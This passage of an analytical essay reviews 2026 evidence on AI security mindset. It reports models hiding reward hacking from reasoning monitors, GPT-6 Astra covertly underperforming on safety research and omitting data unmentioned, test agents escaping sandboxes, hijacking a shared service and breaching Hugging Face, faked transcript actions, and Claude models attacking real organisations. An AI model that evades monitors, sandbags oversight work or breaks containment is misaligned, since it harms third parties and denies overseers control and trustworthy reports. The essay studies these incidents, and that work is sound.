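OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. After OpenAI released it to some of its staff, the model behaved badly in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access with closer monitoring. This is a small example of the difference between testing and real use, and it supports Byrnes's warning about new conditions. It also supports people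 who trust trial and error, since OpenAI noticed the failures and could withdraw the model. Byrnes expects neither to be possible in the case he fears.

### Penalising written reasoning at Google

By 2026 companies had begun to publish experiments that bear directly on the questions Pope and his critic had left open. Some of the clearest concern the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Developers use other programs, called monitors, to check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

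One thing the monitors look for is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating, for example by passing a program's tests without writing a program that works. In Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report:

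| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, talk of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

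This is good evidence for the argument from optimisation. Nothing in the training process was reasoning about how to defeat the developers, yet rewarding the model for an innocent-looking record made the record look more innocent while the model still misbehaved. Pope's claim that training will not adapt to defeat an alignment technique therefore holds only if the technique has no effect on the reward. When a check does affect the reward, training also selects for ways around it.

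The remedy is close to Pope's own rule about rewards. thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report, that Google avoids "training directly against our monitors" and does not use their output as a training signal. This is also more secure than a cleverer penalty, because it removes the pressure to hide instead of trying to detect every kind of hiding. The evidence is one small run and one comparison, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. thezvi also suspects that indirect pressure can still make reasoning less informative.

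### Teaching reasons and teaching cheating

How far training generalises beyond its examples matters to both sides. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of making older Claude models behave better. Training a model directly on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour improved its scores on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents that explained how Claude should behave, and why, also helped.

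Training on the test cases is a form of ordinary paranoia because it addresses failures that developers have already imagined. Its poor results would not surprise Yudkowsky. The success of teaching reasons supports Pope's view more, because the method resembles raising a child and needed no list of possible attacks. But a low score on one test does not show what a more capable model would do when a person or some other process searches for exceptions.

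*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a September 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model also began to give dangerous medical advice and recommend theft. Yudkowsky was among those who found this encouraging, because it suggested that teaching a model a few good habits might make it good in general.

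A later experiment at Anthropic had the opposite result. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which were easier to cheat on than to solve. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks. Otherwise it behaved no worse than the normal version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that its work would be graded and putting a grader in plain view.

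Pope's side can take encouragement that months of bad incentives, or at least a concentrated dose of them, did not make the model hostile to humanity in general. Yudkowsky's side can point to the same model to show why ordinary tests are not enough. A tester who asked for help with terrorism in the usual way would have found nothing wrong, because discovering the failure required knowing about the grader. The researchers knew where to look because they had created the problem themselves.

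### Covert underperformance at OpenAI

The most direct evidence on whether a model can work against its supervisors came from OpenAI. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it considered its best model. At the launch, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki warned that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). OpenAI's staff had already noticed that, on safety research, Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher spent days on a study of sabotage by AI models without making progress, then advanced rapidly after switching to a different model.

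IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes the investigation that followed in detail. OpenAI's researchers prepared pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version appeared to be safety research and the other research on making AI more capable. They used a hidden list of requirements to measure how much work the model had done.

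Astra met about 10% of the requirements when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference. The researchers then removed various groups of attempts to see what explained the six-point gap:

| Attempts left in the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
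| Also without stated plans to hold back secretly | 4.7 |
| Also without any sign of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore occurred in attempts where Astra had expressed some ethical doubt, even briefly, but had not refused or written down a plan to do less. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. The researchers found no evidence that it was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, and thought excessive caution was the most likely explanation. In a comment quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Marcus Williams suggested that the model found the tasks "sketchy" but did not want to refuse them openly.

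This falls some way short of the hostile intelligence that Pope agreed would justify a security mindset. Some of the tasks, such as training a model to evade monitors, might make a conscientious person uneasy too. But the practical effect was much the same as an adversary's. A model assigned to safety work did less of it, concealed this, and mostly escaped the monitors meant to catch misbehaviour. In one case it left a scoring model's reasoning out of exported data and decided not to mention the omission. The model was probably acting on moral qualms rather than malice, but the commenter who asked whether safety techniques would still work on a model that thinks about them had identified a real problem.

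The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In some tests, one of the automated graders used at that stage gave higher scores for secretly doing less than for refusing openly or doing the whole job. The researchers could not establish that the grader caused the problem. If it did, OpenAI had unknowingly broken Pope's rule about rewards, which would show that the rule is sound but hard to follow.

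Another result counts in Pope's favour. The researchers suspected that a particular set of training examples had caused the gap, so they subtracted the changes those examples had made to the finished model's numerical weights, and the gap disappeared. Pope had listed this kind of arithmetic on models among the ways machine learning differs from computer security, and nothing comparable works on a hostile person. However, this is not a normal way to repair a model, and further experiments did not show that the examples were enough to explain the behaviour.

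The behaviour was less common outside the experiment. In OpenAI's internal records, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to hold back without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures are probably too low, since such decisions seldom appeared in its written reasoning. Soares, quoted by thezvi, saw the episode as a sign that developers did not understand their models and that it was "time to back off". A six-point gap in one model is not enough on its own to support that conclusion, but it is a reason to distrust safety research done by a model that nobody has checked for this problem.

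Both sides can cite results from the newest models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test of reward hacking in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. Two of Anthropic's latest models cheated 4.1% of the time, and several other companies' models had rates above 10%. Pope had expected ordinary engineering to deal with problems like this, and the variation between models suggests that it can. But even at the lowest rate, an agent that met a hundred such opportunities a day would cheat at least once on about 55% of days.

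OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were less encouraging. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the model was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

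## AI tests that reached outside systems, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during hacking tests. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to learn what it could do if misused. They switch off some of the usual safeguards, because they can learn little about a model's hacking abilities if it refuses to attack anything. Safety then depends mostly on the evaluation environment, the supposedly isolated computers on which the test runs. Models at both companies got out of that environment and reached the internet. OpenAI's staff had several warnings beforehand, but Anthropic's staff had none until they looked.

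### OpenAI's warnings, May to July

OpenAI's test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model worked on the tasks as agents, which could run programs and keep going for days without a person's help. Each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest record of what its staff noticed and when.

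The first warning came in late May, while OpenAI was training new research models. An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet when it was not allowed to. This looked like one of Felten's harmless failures, odd but not obviously dangerous. The people who later had to deal with the consequences did not learn how significant it was.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Investigators traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a shared internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI has not explained why, but they may have thought the test was working as intended, since a hacking test is bound to set off hacking alarms. The on-call staff apparently did not know that agents had taken administrator control of the shared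 service the day before.

The service crashed late on 4 July under the agents' traffic. On 5 July responders found signs of the takeover, opened a security incident, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They then closed the route the agents had used and told the software's developer about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff in June. Restarting was safe only if closing the known route was enough to contain the agents, but just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

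Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied some of its private code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a new alert about the company's network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

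OpenAI therefore had the evidence for eight weeks, but it was divided among different people. Letting the test continue after the June alert somewhat resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, but OpenAI's staff seem never to have considered the warnings together. The repairs of 5 July were ordinary paranoia in Yudkowsky's sense, because they blocked one path but left in place many agents with a reason to look for others.

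Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

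ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were thus about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

Many of the unsolved tasks probably have no solution, though some may just be very hard. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the flaw the task specifies. The impossible tasks were unintentional, because it is not always easy to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable.

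When a task can't be solved as intended, a model can pass only by doing something the task's designers did not intend. A weak model, or one that gives up easily, would score zero and do no harm. But OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and gave some agents far more computing time than its customers can use. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around broken tasks by tampering with the computers they were running on.

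OpenAI had the scores, so it could have counted the unsolved tasks before July. When models kept scoring zero on the same task, it could have checked whether the task was broken. It seems to have treated the zeros only as a measure of how much the models still had to improve.

### What outside investigators could check

Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report and let in investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three of them spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were unpaid but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

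METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood agree with OpenAI that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, but they differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI's summary emphasises agents looking up solutions. METR and Redwood think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because the agents already had a way to produce the flags but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting their flags days earlier.

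Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them and were trying to deceive an examiner. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained actions that agents had faked, all apparently in small experiments. The agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the scorer, not people, but people also rely on those transcripts to find out what happened.

OpenAI's summary quotes several agents that refused to take part in the attack. But by METR and Redwood's count, more than 90% of 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack soon joined in, though agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

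The investigation had serious limits, which the investigators acknowledge. They had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also say that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions.

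The investigators asked about the agents, not the staff. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned remedies and the question of how the behaviour arose in training. METR wants outsiders to examine that last question after such incidents and, according to The Decoder, recommends experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes. Because of these limits, nobody independent has checked OpenAI's account of who knew what in May, June and July. The account is unflattering enough to be believable, but the Cyber Safety Review Board's questioning of Microsoft showed how much a company's first account can leave out.

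OpenAI still deserves credit for going public just one day after making the connection. It might not have been able to keep the secret for long, because Hugging Face had already found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. But nothing forced OpenAI to publish the dates of its missed warnings or hand over more than a thousand unedited transcripts.

### Anthropic's open connection

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. The earliest of these six runs dated from April.

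The tests came from Irregular, a company that builds evaluation environments for AI developers. Each test told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company had checked. Anthropic admits that either company could have tested every possible connection beforehand, watched the runs as they happened, or examined the records more thoroughly afterwards.

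The models could reach the internet because nothing blocked them. Anthropic's safety argument depended on the statement "there is no internet access", which somebody could have tested before the first run by trying to open an outside website from inside the environment. Anthropic had already written this assumption down as a fact in the instructions to the model, so Yudkowsky's advice to write down assumptions would have helped only if someone had then checked it.

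The false statement also did harm, because a model told it has no connection has reason to treat any real company it finds as part of the exercise. In one test, the invented target shared its name with a real business, which the model attacked in four runs. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which helps explain why nobody noticed. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. The affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

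From April, Anthropic had redirected about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that "what this work missed was evaluations". The company had been protecting its models and its customers' data. A test full of invented companies looked low-risk because it contained nothing worth stealing, but Anthropic had overlooked the harm that the model being tested could do to third parties.

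Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI recognise its part in the break-in, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review. The review was a good decision, and Anthropic published the results even though the victims had not complained. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to Anthropic in September, objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair criticism of the period before July. METR (2026) also ran an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

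### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real.

By September both points looked weaker. Anthropic had rerun the models from various moments in the incidents, changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The newest model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It said it should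 not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements.

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute supports the revised explanation. From 25 to 28 July, the institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain the 9 of 43 runs in which the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic later reran one of these attacks with a warning about real people added to the model's notes. When the warning was given beforehand, the chance that the model would start an attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model abandoned it only 2% of the time, or 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the victims were real. A developer who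 relies on the model's own judgement therefore needs to give it the right instructions before it begins.

The July count was also incomplete. Anthropic had searched only the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and missed others that were also connected. The search had therefore relied on an unchecked assumption about connections, as the original tests had. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as severe.

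Because all four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a supply-chain problem rather than four separate failures by models. This explains why the connection was open in each case, but not why models kept attacking after they had evidence that the targets were real.

METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents too, for an initial eight weeks. It has broader access than it had at OpenAI, including records from outside the period of the incidents and employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Until METR publishes its findings, there is no independent account to compare with Anthropic's two explanations.

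### Remedies, and whether they work

Both companies paused some training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. OpenAI also withdrew the research model, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The main changes to testing were these:

| Weakness | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Two independent layers of network controls for high-risk work | A check that the environment is sealed before every test |
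| Impossible tasks | Training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping | Test builders should confirm that each task has a solution |
| Monitoring | Automatic monitoring of models' reasoning in all tests where capable models use tools | Automatic blocking of attempts to escape, which also ends the task |
| Unclear limits | Training to stay within the original task and permissions | Instructions that state what is off limits, such as "You should not access the internet" |

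Anthropic requires the same practices of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The small change in wording is sensible because an instruction not to use the internet still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

OpenAI's most important change may be that it now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas NASA asked Thiokol's engineers to prove that launching was unsafe. A 30-minute limit would have been fast enough in July, when more than eleven hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's credentials and the first command that agents ran on its servers. But the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June only if somebody had classed that alert as severe.

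Most of the evidence that the remedies work comes from the companies and concerns incidents they already understood. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the break-in, so one would expect them to detect it. The older monitors had not been running on these tests.

Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its trials. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Even at the lower rate, a developer would still need a test environment that contains the model.

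In October Anthropic reported more cases from its review, this time involving government websites. OpenAI had confirmed in September that its agents had interfered with federal websites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a case in which an Anthropic model, told to perform example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police said the tip was dated 18 July and that they had flagged it as spam. This happened before Anthropic's new rules, so it does not show that they failed. Anthropic has since dropped some tests that used live websites and moved others to offline copies, where a model can still fill in a false tip but the police will not receive it.

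## Why a security mindset may be uncommon in AI development

Anthropic's open internet connection and OpenAI's scattered warnings show that staff at both companies failed to question their assumptions about particular tests, but not that a security mindset is rare among AI developers in general. Researchers can't easily measure how common the mindset is directly, but they have graded companies' written safety policies and questioned people who build machine-learning systems.

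### What companies have put in writing

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would find and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

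Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with its engineers about early signs of danger. Two other criteria are closer to the definition of a security mindset. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that it had not already listed. Ten companies scored 10% or lower on stating the assumptions behind their protections against losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scored 50% for acknowledging that such protections rest on assumptions, although it did not state the assumptions behind each one.

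These grades are based on companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI scored 50% on risk culture, partly for saying that it might survey its employees, yet it released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results it had promised in its framework to share. The researchers also deliberately set a high standard, but that cannot explain all of the shortfall, because a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

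### What practitioners worry about

Interviews and surveys also suggest that a security mindset is uncommon in AI development, though most are several years old. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). All of them said the security of their AI systems mattered, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to address attacks on machine learning. One interviewee said the subject "looks futuristic". Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software already resisted such attacks.

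Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 practitioners for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* and identified three obstacles to defending their systems. Their employers gave them little motivation or training, they could not judge how much danger they were in, and their organisations rewarded other goals.

A newer paper, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), reports a survey of twelve professionals. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. This evidence is suggestive but weak. If there were no real link, results as strong as the two for security would arise by chance 1.7% and 3.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% and 5.6% for the two for machine learning.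 The usual cut-off of 5% therefore separates two nearly equal figures, 3.5% and 5.6%. The researchers also ran six such tests, and a common correction for that would lower the cut-off to about 0.8%, which neither security result meets. Some participants came from a 2023 cybersecurity conference, so they may have cared about security more than most.

Most of this research concerns organisations that use machine learning, not the few companies that build the most powerful models and employ full-time red teams. A security mindset seems to have been uncommon in the wider industry in the early 2020s, but the evidence on the leading companies consists mainly of their frameworks and the incidents they have disclosed.

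### Protecting the weights

We would expect a company with a security mindset to guard its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 further training examples undid a model's safety training.

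Stelling and colleagues scored companies between 0% and 74% for the anti-theft measures each company described. Amazon scored highest, with nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40% because they gave details for one level of danger but were vague about the next. xAI and the South Korean company Naver gave no details.

A company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures, so a low score is weak evidence that theft would be easy. It is more worrying that eight companies scored 10% or less on showing that their measures were sufficient. Amazon again did best, with 50%, because it had used mathematical methods to verify some of its protections. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might organise superintelligence research, is blunter, describing research at the leading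 laboratories as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. The public version is redacted, which makes this judgement hard to check.

### Averages and missing specifications

One explanation for the shortage is that people in machine learning work mainly to improve average performance. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) attributes the problem more to social and cultural barriers than to technical ones. Academics, companies and government researchers all have reasons to treat small gains in summary scores as the main sign of progress, but these scores hide the rare failures that attackers look for. By some counts, research on attacks made up less than 1% of academic work on AI.

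In *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title refers to a common measure of performance, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that developers mistake a good score for one component for evidence that a whole system is safe. They cite an American program that chose patients for extra medical care, using healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Far less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but had not questioned the stand-in.

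Machine-learning researchers broke most of the published defences for image classifiers and chatbots. They had the same training as the designers, so a habit of thinking in averages cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike the designers, they got credit for finding failures, which suggests that incentives matter at least as much as training.

Another explanation is that nobody can write down exactly what a language model should do. Developers typically ask people to rank a model's answers, train a second program to predict the rankings, and use its predictions as rewards. Spelda and Stritecky point out that people rank inconsistently and that the second program may learn the wrong pattern from their rankings. They think the procedure adapts a model to a purpose, such as following instructions, but cannot guarantee that the model is safe.

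Testing cannot fill the gap, according to an argument borrowed from ordinary software. Even a simple program has far too many possible paths to test them all, and the same is true of the inputs in Yudkowsky's calculation. Anyone who infers reliability from a sample of paths has to assume something about how errors are distributed among the untested ones.

But this argument applies to ordinary programs too, and security specialists learned to cope with them. They could read a program and rebuild it around a small part they could check, as Anderson's panel proposed for the Air Force. AI developers cannot yet do this with a trained model. That makes a security mindset harder to act on, but it should also make developers more suspicious. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes similarly treated the poor fit between AI and established safety engineering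 as an indictment of OpenAI and the other groups racing to build AGI.

### Cheap failures

For most of the field's history, a mistake by an AI system was embarrassing at worst. If a photo program mislabelled a cat, no one was harmed and the company could correct the error in the next version, so developers could often sensibly ignore attackers.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that organisations had more defences if they had encountered threats or expected to become targets. This fits the idea that people develop a security mindset after being harmed. The causation could also run the other way, since organisations with good defences are more likely to notice attacks.

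A reader of one of Yudkowsky's essays, who had worked for a fraud-detection consultancy, made the same point about banks. The reader had seen large, successful firms detect fraud badly. But those firms lost a small and fairly predictable sum each year, and the much stricter precautions that security experts wanted might have cost more than they saved. Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning for software that destroys nothing important when it fails. He objects to people who keep reasoning this way when a failure could ruin the company or cause something worse.

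Of the proposed causes, this one has perhaps the best support and is the most likely to fade. Jailbreaks, break-ins and government bans have made failures damaging for the leading companies. But experience may teach people only about the failures they have already had. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tightened their test environments only after models had escaped from them.

### Rivals and release dates

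Competition is another plausible cause, because careful work takes longer. Yudkowsky estimates that a secure version of a new kind of system needs at least 50% more development time or two more years, whichever is less. He adds that any fast way to build something carefully can be turned into a faster way to build it carelessly. His estimate is a guess, but the Multics improvements took more than a decade to be certified, which suggests that it is not unreasonably high.

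Companies' own policies make allowances for competitive pressure. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that let the companies judge their safeguards by comparison with competitors. Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival released a dangerous model without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. That may be true for any one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

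Kroll and colleagues compare the AI industry with Boeing, which suppressed safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX because of business pressure. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the airliner, in ways pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Rivalry did not have this effect in the cipher contests, because a broken cipher lost. But customers of AI companies, like buyers of operating systems, can see a new product's abilities much more easily than its hidden faults.

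### Open publication

Yudkowsky also blames the field's custom of publishing everything. In a document he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI published in 2022, he describes how colleagues discourage exceptions to this custom. Whenever somebody proposes keeping a discovery secret, a colleague answers that another group will publish something similar within six months, and treats the proposal as a sign of arrogance.

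Open publication is the least convincing explanation for why a security mindset may be uncommon in AI development. Cryptographers have this mindset more than almost anyone, and they publish their designs so that others can break them. At Oak Ridge, secrecy nearly killed people because they did not know what they were handling.

Publishing a model differs from publishing a cipher, which is still protected by its key. A model's weights have no separate key, and a company that releases them cannot take them back. A developer can reasonably publish its safety tests while keeping its weights secret. Yudkowsky wanted to keep even some ideas inside a small group, which would also leave fewer people able to find mistakes in them.

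### Safety staff who can only advise

People who see a danger may not have the power to act on it. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies. Eight scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, seven scored zero for internal audit, and seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

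The two highest-scoring companies do better on this, at least on paper. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer whose duties include approving training and release decisions. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews evidence about dangerous abilities, and a board committee that can reverse management's decisions. But OpenAI's leaders may decide without the advisory group, which limits the group's power.

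This kind of authority does not create a security mindset, but its absence can drive away people who have one. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay described a large company whose security staff left for other jobs because they were tired of having no influence. Kroll and colleagues recommend creating senior safety posts and rewarding "curmudgeons", people who criticise everything by temperament.

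### Code that AI writes

AI tools may be weakening the security mindset of programmers who already have one. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched them program with an AI assistant. The tasks involved security, but none of the engineers mentioned it in their first request to the assistant, even though some had described the relevant dangers in the interview minutes earlier. Engineers who had learned their trade before AI tools existed did not reliably do better than those who had always used them.

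The engineers still thought about security, but later, when they were reviewing what the assistant had written and were short of time. Several had come up with their own remedies, such as limiting what the assistant could do or asking it afterwards whether any security problems remained. In 1972, Anderson's panel had warned against this kind of shift from prevention to repair.

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes how AI assistants tend to prioritize working code over secure code unless the request is specific, such as an instruction to hash passwords with a salt. Most developers don't know enough about security to ask for such things. They adopted the tools to save time, so it is also unrealistic to expect them to use that time to check the results.

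Bappy and colleagues had no comparison group working without AI, and programmers often forgot about security before these tools existed, as did most of the students Tahaei and colleagues interviewed. The engineers also used a 2025 model, and newer ones may write safer code by default. The study is good evidence that knowing about a danger does not make people act on it, but weaker evidence that AI caused the lapse. Several researchers had noticed a shortage of security mindset at AI companies years earlier, so the study can hardly explain that shortage.

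### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky argues against trying to fix a missing security mindset by hiring somebody who has one in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to the dialogue about password files. One character, Mr Topaz, runs a company building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. He intends to think about security once he has a working prototype. One of his investors asks a security expert called Coral to give him some tips, and she replies that tips will not help.

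Coral argues that an adviser has to win an argument over every precaution and soon runs out of goodwill. A leader without a security mindset also cannot tell a real expert from a confident talker, so will probably hire the wrong person. And nobody can add security at the end, because every part an attacker can reach, and every part connected to it, has to be sound. For a project as hard as a secure operating system, she wants three experienced security professionals with high authority, one of them a cofounder.

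She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might make his odds five times better, or 200,000 to 1 against, but his chance of success would still be practically zero (0.0005%).

The title refers to the curve that converts odds into probabilities. If x is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Multiplying the odds by five always adds about 1.6 to x, but the effect on the probability depends on where the project starts:

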